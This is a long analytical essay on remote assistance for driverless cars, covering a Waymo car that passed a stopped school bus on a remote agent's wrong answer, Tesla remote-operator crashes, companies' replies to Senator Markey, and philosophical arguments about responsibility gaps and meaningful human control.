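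The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two other possibilities, that the agent had no US driving licence and that a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither fits the facts well. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines. A picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown a stationary bus with its arms out, though a more serious connection failure might explain the wrong answer.

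The wrong answer may have a more ordinary explanation. Three cars passed between the bus and the Waymo car, in the lane next to the bus, and might have blocked the view when the agent needed it. An agent who saw traffic passing might have assumed that the signals were off. The question may also have contributed, because it asked about two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off.

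### What the recall had already fixed

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses since at least September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first investigation, describes a case in Atlanta. A car came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side.

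Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

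Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying put for an active school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

The fix had therefore been in place for eight weeks when the car stopped on East Oltorf Street. It seems to have worked as intended, since the car stayed where it was until the agent answered. But changing how the software weighs obstruction could not help once the agent had told it that there was no signal to wait for, so a different failure led to the same result.

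Waymo cars had received at least two dozen violations for passing school buses in Austin by late January, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November, the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running, but the district says Waymo refused. Stopping during those hours would have kept the cars away from the buses, so neither the software nor an agent would have had to read the signals correctly.

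Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do, and that the district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by humans. A fair comparison would need violation rates, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. The East Oltorf Street incident does support his point about human behaviour, since four vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting.

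In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports, from the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The total is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which doesn't contradict NHTSA, because a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a ticket.

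NHTSA has opened an inquiry but has not reached a finding. It says most of the incidents happened after the update, so the update didn't end the problem. Incidents may still have become rarer, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and a longer period after the fix could contain more of them. The published accounts don't separate cars that moved off by themselves from cars that moved on a remote agent's answer. If many moved on an agent's answer, Waymo would have to change how it uses its agents as well as how its cars treat buses.

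The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which puts its conclusions in early 2027.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Five weeks after the car passed the bus, Waymo said publicly that an agent provides advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". In an example the company gave Markey, an agent suggested a route around an obstacle, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. Waymo says it designed the software to refuse unsafe paths and checks that every release does so.

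This protection depends on the car detecting something that conflicts with the advice. With the cyclist, it could compare the suggested path with its sensor data. On East Oltorf Street, the lane ahead was evidently clear, since the car drove along it without hitting anything. The car needed to stay stopped because of what the bus's lights and arms meant, and its question to the agent was about that meaning. Once the software accepted the answer "No", little else would have kept the car from moving.

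Waymo also says that its cars keep checking an agent's suggestions in case the scene has changed. Here the agent's answer was wrong from the start, and the scene hadn't changed when the car passed the extended arms.

Other companies' assurances have the same weakness. Zoox wrote to Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But a car has no access to reality except through its own sensors and software, and it asks for help mostly when their output is ambiguous. (Waymo says its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, as an extra check, so the question alone doesn't reveal how uncertain the software was.)

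To reject a wrong answer to a factual question, the software has to keep its own estimate and weigh the answer against it. Suppose the car's cameras suggested a 90 per cent chance that the signals were on, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

*(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 per cent*

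Both inputs are invented, but they show that a substantial risk can remain even after a good agent answers, if the car's own evidence points the other way. A one-in-six chance of illegally passing a bus with children around it is a strong reason to wait, especially when waiting takes a minute. If the car's initial estimate had been 50 per cent, the same "No" would have reduced the risk to 2 per cent.

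If a second agent also answered "No", the 16 per cent would fall to about 0.4 per cent, provided the two agents made their mistakes independently. They might not, because both would see the same picture, perhaps with the same car blocking the view.

Waymo could also split the question in two and ask whether the vehicle is a school bus, then whether its lights are flashing. Or it could have the car stay put while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever an agent says. A car that wrongly detected a stop arm on a parked bus might then block the lane indefinitely, so the car could ask a supervisor after a minute or two instead of relying on one agent's answer.

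In the East Oltorf Street case, a trained person made the decision, as the accountability argument requires, and got it wrong even though no emergency forced a quick answer. This one error doesn't show that people usually read a bus's signals less accurately than the software does. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to Peña, and the company has not published how often its agents answer correctly.

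### Five Tesla crashes with a remote person driving

In its letter to Markey, Tesla called direct control by remote staff a last resort. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and only if the car's software grants access. The car then goes no faster than 10 miles per hour. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for the emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it.

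NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. For about a year, Tesla was the only operator to black out all of its crash descriptions. It released all 17 in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, and they showed that most of the crashes weren't the software's fault. Two happened while a remote operator was driving.

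Three more have followed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the first, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* covers the other two.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed | Who was aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | a metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph | safety monitor, no passengers |
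| January 2026 | Austin | a construction barricade | 9 mph | safety monitor, no passengers |
| May 2026 | Houston | a tree stump | 2 mph | no injuries reported |
| August 2026 | Dallas | a parked SUV | 0.4 mph | no passengers |
| August 2026 | Austin | a dumpster | 1 mph | no passengers |

In each case, a remote person was trying to help a car through an awkward place. In July 2025, the car wouldn't go forward, so its safety monitor asked for support. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove up the kerb. In Houston, the car had stopped on a dead-end road, and the operator drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a stump that Tesla described as hidden. In Dallas, the car was between a concrete mixer and the SUV it hit. The dumpster stood in an alley opposite a utility pole.

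The cars hit only stationary objects, so these crashes have little to do with the speed of human reactions. The operators could have stopped and looked again. They seem to have misjudged the car's position relative to a nearby object, or not to have seen the object at all. Remote operators have difficulty judging depth over video, as Tener and Lanir noted, and the gap between a truck and a parked SUV leaves little room for error. Delay may have contributed to the two faster crashes, but Tesla has disclosed no latency figures.

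The two faster crashes also fit poorly with Tesla's justification for remote driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both. If that is right, someone already in the car could have driven it by hand, and there was no need to wait for anyone to arrive. The monitor also didn't prevent either crash.

### Why five crashes give no rate

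Counting these crashes takes some care. NHTSA's form has a field for the type of driver, and Tesla first entered a remote driver there in the Houston report, then again in both August reports. The crashes of July 2025 and January 2026 can be recognised only from their descriptions, so a search of the driver field alone would miss them. Motorhead's late-November newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), also counts five cases with remote operators in NHTSA's latest data, but does not make clear whether that is the running total.

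Tesla's crash reports leave out the remote operators who freed a car without hitting anything, and Tesla won't say how many there were. Electrek remarked in July that every remote intervention in the reports had ended in a collision, but this doesn't show how often interventions fail. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce, de fapt* makes this point about the five crashes. Five crashes would mean that one attempt in 20 went wrong if Tesla's staff had driven cars remotely 100 times, or one in 2,000 if they had done it 10,000 times.

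Even if the number of attempts were known, five crashes would give only a rough estimate of the crash rate. If crashes happen independently of each other, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average is about 1.6 to 11.7 crashes over the same amount of remote driving, a roughly sevenfold range.

Comparing these crashes with those of ordinary drivers would be unfair to Tesla, because hardly anyone reports touching a parked car at 0.4 miles per hour. If remote driving is as rare as Tesla says, remote operators probably crash much more often per mile than its software does. The five crashes are 14 per cent of the 36 that Tesla has reported for its robotaxis, while remote driving would make up far less than 14 per cent of the distance its cars cover. But remote operators take over in dead ends and narrow alleys where the software is already stuck, and nobody knows how well the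 software would have done there.

The severity of the crashes is easier to judge than their frequency. None of the five injured anyone, and the last three happened at 2 miles per hour or less. Tesla may have told its operators to drive more slowly after January, or the low speeds may be chance.

### When the person and the software disagree

Waymo's and Tesla's designs differ most when the person wants one thing and the software calculates another.

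If a remote person suggests a path forward and a Waymo car's software detects a fence across that path, the car should refuse. Motional told Markey that its cars behave the same way, for example when an object is in the path. May Mobility said that its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

In a Tesla, the software makes its main decision before the remote operator starts driving, when it can deny access. The company says the software also checks the connection and the vehicle's health, requires the car to be stationary, and limits speed and acceleration. Tesla calls these conditions a "safety envelope" and doesn't list automatic braking for obstacles among them. Limiting speed makes a collision less severe but doesn't prevent it. In the cars that crashed, the software either left the obstacles to the operator or tried to stop and failed.

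Direct control works better than a software veto when the software is wrong about the obstacle, as when it takes an empty bag for something solid. In that situation, a car whose software can overrule the operator will not move. Motional leaves the car where it is and sends someone out to it, whereas Tesla's operator could drive past. A software veto will therefore occasionally leave a car stranded, which can matter a great deal if it is blocking a fire engine, while direct control will occasionally result in minor damage to the car.

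In the school bus case, the software sent the remote agent a question and followed the answer, so there was no open disagreement. Waymo describes its system as being in charge throughout, which is true in the sense that the software steered and braked. But the agent supplied the fact on which the decision to move depended. Whether the car or the agent has the final say therefore depends on the question. The car can check a path that the agent suggests, but it may have nothing to check the agent's reading of a signal against, in which case the agent's answer determines what the car does.

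| Situation | Advice the car may refuse (Waymo) | Direct control (Tesla) |
|---|---|---|
| The person says go, and the software detects an obstacle | The car waits or refuses | The car may deny access beforehand; once the person is driving, they have hit obstacles |
| The person says go, and the software is unsure what a signal means | The car may follow the answer, as in Austin | The person decides |
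| The software wrongly detects an obstacle | The car may stay stuck | The person can drive past, if the software grants access |
| The connection fails | The car keeps driving and looks for a place to pull over | Tesla checks the connection before accepting commands, but hasn't described what follows if it fails later |

Shared control, where the car can override the person, would probably have prevented the crashes into the fence and the barricade if the car's sensors had detected those objects. It would have helped less with a stump hidden in grass. It also wouldn't have kept the Waymo car behind the bus, because no collision was imminent.

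There may also be disagreement over whether a car should stay where it is after a crash. Waymo told Markey in a letter that when a car detects a collision, it alerts a remote operator within about a tenth of a second and asks for confirmation, but will pull over "with or without this confirmation". This resembles what a car did in San Francisco when it dragged a woman along a street, although a Waymo car may well have better information about where an injured person is. Waymo's description also doesn't quite match what happened in Santa Monica three weeks before the letter, when one of its cars hit a girl and stayed in its lane until an agent directed it to the kerb. The rule may have exceptions for pedestrians that Waymo didn't mention.

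Neither company hands emergencies to its remote staff. Waymo wrote that it doesn't design its requests for help to avoid collisions in real time, and that the car brakes and takes evasive action by itself. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive, but its 2-mile-per-hour limit for taking over also rules out a split-second handover. An operator who saw a child run in front of a Tesla travelling at 30 miles per hour couldn't take control until the car had almost stopped.

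### What the seven companies told the Senate

Senator Markey sent the companies 14 questions on 3 February 2026. Aurora and Waymo answered two weeks later, but Tesla did not answer until 26 March. His office could not force them to answer in this exchange, and several questions went unanswered.

| Company | Can remote staff drive? | Where they work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | no | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US |
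| May Mobility | no | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US |
| Motional | no | Las Vegas | US, except for a few staff with a physical disability |
| Nuro | no | United States | US |
| Tesla | yes, up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | no, apart from a 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US, or Philippine for staff there |
| Zoox | no | United States | US |

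Waymo built its 2-mile-per-hour tool for a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States could prompt the car to creep forward a short distance, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it was fully on the shoulder. The company says nobody has used the tool outside training. Because the agent can't steer the car towards anything new, the tool removes most of the judgement that went wrong in the Tesla crashes.

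Markey's office objects most strongly to Waymo's centres in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. It argues that foreign laws may apply to the work and that someone who has never passed a US driving test may not know US road rules. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local road rules, tests them for drugs and alcohol, and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against an industry guideline. The audit included a several-day visit to one of the centres.

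The senator's concern about licences is reasonable, because an agent may need to know the law, such as school bus rules, to answer correctly. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so bringing the work back to the United States would not have prevented that error. A single mistake can't show whether American or overseas centres are more accurate, and Waymo hasn't published accuracy figures for either.

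Working conditions differ between the companies, partly because no federal standard governs them. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla limits its operators to five days in a row and uses software to detect inattention. Aurora and May Mobility keep personal devices away from the workstations, and Waymo bans them from the operations floor. These rules at least remove the distraction that the NTSB found in Tempe.

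The companies were least forthcoming about how often their staff intervene. Each had its own reason:

- Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests doesn't matter much, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers.
- May Mobility said its numbers change quickly, aren't comparable with other companies' and could mislead.
- Nuro warned that publishing operational details could create security weaknesses.
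- Aurora replied that the frequency varies.
- Motional gave a breakdown without a total. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent.
- Tesla and Zoox gave no figure. Tesla cited trade secrets in general terms.

Waymo has a fair point about raw requests, since a car that asks for help and then solves the problem by itself hasn't relied on anyone. But Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed what the car did. Waymo's objection doesn't apply to that figure, and the company withheld it too. May Mobility's worry about comparability is a better argument for a common definition, which a regulator could write, than for secrecy.

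Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how often a remote answer is wrong or how often a remote drive ends in a crash. They also can't test the companies' claim that their cars reject bad advice, because they don't know how often agents gave bad advice and how often the cars followed it. The companies probably have much of this information. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, Aurora records each session, and May Mobility films its agents' screens.

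Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Only Motional said plainly that it had had none. Aurora answered that its specialists only advise the trucks, but that doesn't rule out a part in such incidents, since the agent in Michigan also only gave advice. Zoox and May Mobility referred him to their public crash reports, which might not include a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential on 17 February, five weeks after its car had passed the bus on an agent's advice. The NTSB published the facts two weeks after that reply. Tesla did not answer the question. Two of its cars had already crashed while a remote operator was driving, and the public learned how only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports.

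## Choosing between two victims: must an accountable person decide?

None of the emergencies in Santa Monica, Tempe or San Francisco involved choosing which of two people to hit. Braking sooner would have been right in all three. The accountability argument is more appealing when no response is clearly right, and philosophers usually examine it with an invented case.

Suppose a driverless car is going downhill at 30 miles per hour when its brakes fail. Thirty metres ahead, a cyclist has fallen in the left half of the lane and a pedestrian is crossing the right half. Lorries parked on both sides leave no way round. The car can avoid either person but not both, and the impact could kill.

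The car will reach the two people in 2.2 seconds. It needs roughly the last 0.9 seconds to steer to one side, and a good connection takes 0.3 seconds round trip. That leaves a remote operator about one second to choose, assuming the operator is already watching this car and has one button for left and another for right. No robotaxi company is known to staff its cars this generously, so if the handover fails under these conditions, it will fail in practice too.

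### An argument first made about weapons

The best-known version of the accountability argument is about war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error, and it has reasons for the attack, but they are bad ones. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge instead, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

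1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The programmers can't be responsible for choices that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The officer who sent the weapon into battle can't be responsible either, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The weapon can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

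A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow compares it to the use of child soldiers. A child can make decisions that no commander controls but doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment, so when children kill civilians, perhaps no one is responsible for the deaths.

The first premise rests on respect. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone answer for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. This argument extends easily to traffic, because if the car kills the cyclist, her family can reasonably ask the same two questions.

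The second and third premises apply less well to self-driving cars, because Sparrow himself has no special objection to weapons that are merely unpredictable. An artillery shell may land in the wrong place, but the officer who ordered the shot accepted that risk and remains responsible. Sparrow finds a gap in responsibility only when a machine forms and revises its own aims, so that its actions no longer reflect anyone else's. A robotaxi's software may have learned to drive from data, and its engineers may be unable to predict what it will do on a particular street, but it doesn't choose its own aims. The company that deploys it therefore seems more like the artillery officer than the commander of a child soldier.

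The fourth premise is fairly secure for cars. Sparrow argues that to punish something, we must make it suffer in a way we could regret if it turned out to be innocent. An engineer who corrects a car's software after a crash isn't punishing the car in that sense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it, because they will make mistakes. That ability might help people correct a machine, but it would do little to satisfy the cyclist's family.

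### Judgement, and acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons, but they thought that most existing objections either depended on faults that engineers might fix or would also rule out driverless cars. They wanted an objection that would hold however good the technology became and, if possible, would not apply to driverless cars.

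Their first argument is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement. As the philosopher John Danaher reconstructs it in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a machine could do so only if someone could reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules, and nobody can. John McDowell, whom Danaher quotes, supports the second premise, since he thought that mechanically applying any set of moral rules, however subtle, would eventually seem wrong in some case.

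Danaher is less convinced by the first step, because a machine can learn from large numbers of sample cases without anybody writing down the principles that connect them. He also doubts that moral judgement is worth having however many mistakes come with it. In his invented example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. It would be odd to prefer the soldier simply because he understands why it is wrong to attack those targets.

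The second argument is about motives. Purves and his colleagues describe a sociopathic soldier who obeys all the laws of war but gives no weight to the suffering he causes. They argue that anyone who would be uneasy about sending this man to fight should be uneasy about sending a machine, since it can't act for moral reasons either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers often act for the right reasons but sometimes for the wrong ones, such as hatred, so a machine that can't act for a wrong reason may be morally preferable.

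This reply also applies to the choice between two people in the road. A remote operator might reflexively steer away from the victim who looks more like a relative, or towards the one who looks homeless, without realizing it. Software can also acquire biases from its data, but engineers can look for them by running the same scene 10,000 times with different people in it, which they can't do with an operator's single reaction.

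Scholars disagree about whether the argument about motives applies to cars. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, sets out two differences between cars and weapons that Purves and his colleagues relied on. Cars exist for a peaceful purpose, and they would make lethal decisions only rarely, whereas weapons make them routinely. Dombrovszki accepts these differences but doubts that they separate the two technologies. If rarity matters, someone has to say how many lethal decisions are acceptable in a machine's lifetime, and nobody has. He also thinks that the commander's intention matters more than the soldier's, which would make the machine's lack of intention less important.

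Purves and his colleagues were not much troubled that their argument might also apply to self-driving cars. They thought any machine that makes serious moral decisions should meet a high standard, and that perhaps none could. But they treat a machine's failure to act for the right reasons as one consideration against using it, which large enough benefits could outweigh. So even if their argument applies fully to cars, it doesn't follow that a car must hand the decision to a person.

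### What the operator can do in one second

Applied to the failed brakes, the two lines of thought combine into an argument for a handover:

1. Someone must be able to answer for a choice about which of two people to hit.
2. A person can answer for the choice only if a person made it, using moral judgement.
3. The car's software has no moral judgement and can't answer for anything.
4. The remote operator has moral judgement and can answer for the choice.

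So the car should let the operator choose. The fourth premise is the one to test first, because the handover achieves nothing without it.

A person has moral judgement, but the operator in the example would have to apply it to a video image that is about 0.15 seconds old and shows two figures getting closer. Drivers given only three seconds to take over from automation still needed more than one second on average, so many operators would not respond in time. The car needs a default for those cases, so its engineers still have to decide in advance what it should do about the cyclist and the pedestrian, which is the decision the handover was supposed to spare them.

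Suppose this operator is quick and presses "left" after 0.9 seconds. She had control in the sense that the car would have gone right if she had pressed the other button. But blaming her is fair only if she also knew, or should have known, what she was doing. She couldn't have worked out whether the cyclist was about to roll clear or whether the pedestrian had seen the car. She may not have understood that the brakes had failed. The cyclist's family would know who chose left, but any reason she gave them would probably be one she thought of afterwards.

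She also chose between two options that the software had prepared. Sparrow noticed this problem in fighter aircraft, where a computer turns raw sensor data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on the computer's classification, so it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible if the icon is wrong. The remote operator depends on the software even more, because she could not have chosen a gap between the lorries if the software had failed to detect it.

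Training operators on hundreds of simulated brake failures might get them to press a button within half a second. But they could respond that fast only by following a simple rule, such as "steer away from whoever is standing". The people who designed the training would then have made the moral choice months earlier, and the operator would be carrying out their rule more slowly than the car could.

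Most people would forgive an operator who guessed wrong in one second, just as they would forgive a driver. This is a problem for the accountability argument, because an operator with a good excuse isn't to blame. The company can say that a human made the decision, and nobody can punish the software. The handover has then created a responsibility gap, whereas without it people could at least have asked who wrote the car's rule.

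The alternative is to blame the operator anyway. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin discussed a similar case in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), where they asked whether the law could make the user of an autonomous car liable by imposing a duty to watch the road and intervene. They thought this legitimate only if the user had a real chance of preventing the accident. Blaming someone for a death she had no real chance to prevent would be a kind of defamation, because it means saying publicly and falsely that her carelessness killed a person.

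The test of whether a person had time to intervene was proposed for someone sitting in the car, but it also suits a remote operator. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, arguably passed it, since she would have had several seconds if she had been watching. An operator with one second of video fails it, and a rule that blamed the operator anyway would make that person a moral crumple zone by design.

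### Two conditions for meaningful control

Diplomats and campaigners want weapons to remain under *meaningful human control*, but for years the phrase had no precise definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one that engineers could design for and that would cover self-driving cars as well as weapons. They reject the idea that a person is in control simply because she is somewhere in the loop. One of their counterexamples, taken from the weapons debate, is a person who pushes a button "in a reflex when a light goes on".

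Their definition has two necessary conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system that does the right thing once meets this condition only if it would have behaved differently had the facts or the reasons been different in a way that matters.

They illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very accurately. Researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Uber's software in Tempe had a comparable fault, since its predictions depended on the label it had given Elaine Herzberg when they should have depended on her movement.

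The second condition, *tracing*, is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and properly understands it. That person needn't be present at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

An operator with one second to decide does badly on both tracking and tracing. To test tracking, imagine that the cyclist and the pedestrian swap places. If the operator had a moral reason for her choice, she should now press the other button. If she pressed "left" because her left hand was quicker, she will press it again, and the system made up of car and operator hasn't tracked any moral reason. She does badly on tracing because she had no time to understand the scene or what the software had done with it. *Human–machine coordination in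 mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* states that suitable controllers must be capable, knowledgeable and aware of their role, and that designers must make sure a system never responds to people who lack these qualities. On that view, the car should ignore her answer, not merely avoid depending on it.

| What settles the choice | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An operator with one second | Weak, since a reflex may ignore which person is where | Weak at the operator; it leads back to whoever designed the handover |
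| A rule that identifiable people wrote and tested | Holds as far as the car detects the facts on which the rule depends | Holds if those people understood the rule and the car |
| Software that nobody examined for such cases | Unknown | Leads only to people who neglected to look |

One objection is that the operator accepted the job. If she knew she would get only one second, some of the responsibility might trace back to that decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that anyone who works with such a system has a duty to check beforehand whether it will let her do what she ought to do. But an employee can rarely inspect the software or test the connection, and they also say that designers must make this kind of check possible. They retell a well-known example in which a captain orders Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. The responsibility traces back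 to the captain, who created the choice, and not to Jim. The remote operator's position is similar, except that the people who put her there presumably meant well.

Modern airliners carry collision avoidance systems. Under normal policy, the pilot defers to the system in a split-second emergency but can override it. If the system is faulty, responsibility may lie with a pilot who skipped a check before take-off, or with the mechanics and designers the pilot relied on. So people can keep meaningful control of an emergency even when a machine decides what to do.

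### Answering for a rule written in advance

The main reply to the accountability argument is that the people who write the car's rule, and the company that puts the car on the road, can answer for what it does. If they can, the second premise of the argument for a handover is false, because a person can answer for a choice that no one made on the spot.

Suppose the company's rule is that a car that can't avoid a collision should steer to hit at the lowest possible speed, and should stay as close as it can to its present course if the speed would be the same either way. An engineer proposed the rule, a safety committee approved it, and both left records. After the crash, the cyclist's family can find out who was responsible and what their reasons were. Sparrow thought relatives were entitled to both. If the family think the reasons are bad, they have someone to sue or campaign against.

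Michael Robillard takes the same view of weapons in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017). He argues that there are no killer robots, "just us", and that talk of the machine's decision hides the decisions of the people who made it and sent it out. This probably goes too far for the kind of machine Sparrow imagined, which revises its own aims, but it reasonably describes a robotaxi.

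Sparrow would answer that programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it. In the robotaxi business, however, the developer often runs the fleet as well, so a company like Waymo can't pass responsibility to someone else by disclosing a limitation.

There will still be crashes in which a cyclist dies even though everybody was careful, including the engineers who tested the brakes and the committee that considered the rule. Nobody deserves blame for such a death, and some people would call this a responsibility gap. But human drivers also have crashes that are nobody's fault, and few people conclude that driving is therefore impermissible. Sparrow allows for accidents of this kind in war. He objects to means of killing for which it is *typically* impossible to hold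 anyone responsible.

The family's need for money is easier to meet, because compensation doesn't require blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that users of autonomous cars could share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all of them impose a risk on others.

Some readers will feel that something is still missing if nobody is to blame for a death. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think this disagreement is older than the technology. In their view, writers on responsibility gaps often misunderstand each other because they don't state their assumptions about what responsibility is. For example, someone who thinks responsibility is a fact about a person's mind at the time of the act will look for such a person and find none. Someone who thinks it depends on our practices of holding each other to account can ask which practice would work best for cars.

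### Reflex and premeditation

The strongest objection to a rule written in advance comes from the philosopher Patrick Lin's *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2013). Lin pointed out that we may forgive a human driver for a bad split-second decision, but that programmers have time to get it right and so bear more responsibility for the result. Swerving into a cyclist is a terrible accident when a driver does it, but it looks more like a premeditated killing when a programmer has instructed the car to do it.

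Lin is right that a reflex and a programmer's deliberate choice differ morally. But that difference is an odd reason for a handover, since supporters of the accountability argument want somebody to bear more responsibility. They can't consistently claim that the operator's reflex is the only human choice worth having and also object that the programmer's choice is too deliberate.

Handing over the decision is still premeditated. The company decides in advance to send the choice to an operator, knowing that she will have one second, and writes a default in case she is too slow. Choosing at random would be just as deliberate. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin remains accountable for the outcome.

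Planning ahead for deaths can be acceptable. Hospitals, for example, decide in advance whom to treat first when there aren't enough beds. Engineers who write the car's rule don't know who the cyclist will be, and they may be cyclists themselves. If the rule lowers the risk for everyone on the street, each person has a reason to accept it beforehand, even though one of them will be killed.

The objection is much stronger when the rule picks out a type of person. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), Lin imagines a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Unlike a driver who swerved towards the older woman once, in a panic, a company that programmed its whole fleet to do so would deliberately make every old person in the city a little less safe.

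Even a well-meant rule can punish people for taking precautions. If the car steers towards whoever is more likely to survive, and the fallen cyclist is wearing a helmet, it will hit the cyclist. Some cyclists might respond by not wearing helmets. Lin raised this problem for motorcyclists. An operator's reflex can't have that effect because it isn't a policy. Lin's point therefore favours reflex over some rules, but a regulator could forbid those rules without involving an operator.

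### How often a car would face the choice

Many critics think the whole discussion is a distraction. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that choices between two victims should not guide engineering or policy because such cases are too contrived to be of practical use.

The example of the cyclist and the pedestrian rather supports them, because it had to begin with failed brakes. If the brakes worked and slowed the car by 8 metres per second every second, it could stop within 30 metres from any speed up to:

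*√(2 × 8 × 30) ≈ 21.9 metres per second, or 49 miles per hour*

So the dilemma would arise only if the car were going faster than 49 miles per hour on a street with two people in it, and in that case the serious mistake happened earlier. The dilemma also depends on the lorries, because without them the car might have steered round both people if it had started at once. The distance a car can move sideways grows roughly with the square of the time available, so a car that waits 1.3 of its 2.2 seconds for an answer gives up about five-sixths of that distance. Asking the operator could therefore force a choice between two victims when the car might have avoided both.

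Real dilemmas would also be less clear than invented ones. Scheutz and Malle describe a car that can't stop for a pedestrian. If it swerves right, it will bounce off parked cars and still hit the pedestrian. Swerving left might save everyone or cause a worse crash, depending on whether the oncoming drivers brake in time. Choosing a direction means judging probabilities, and a car that can measure the oncoming cars' speed is likely to do that better than a person glancing at a screen.

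The question is still meaningful even though these cases are rare, because a company with thousands of cars will eventually meet some that a single driver would never see. Cars also distribute smaller risks between people all the time. A car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming van can leave more room for one only by leaving less for the other. People accept that engineers set this margin beforehand and that the car doesn't consult a remote operator. A choice between two victims differs mainly in how likely the harm is.

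None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey in 2026 described a system that would ask an operator to choose between victims. The operator's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin weakens the assumption that asking a person is a safeguard in itself.

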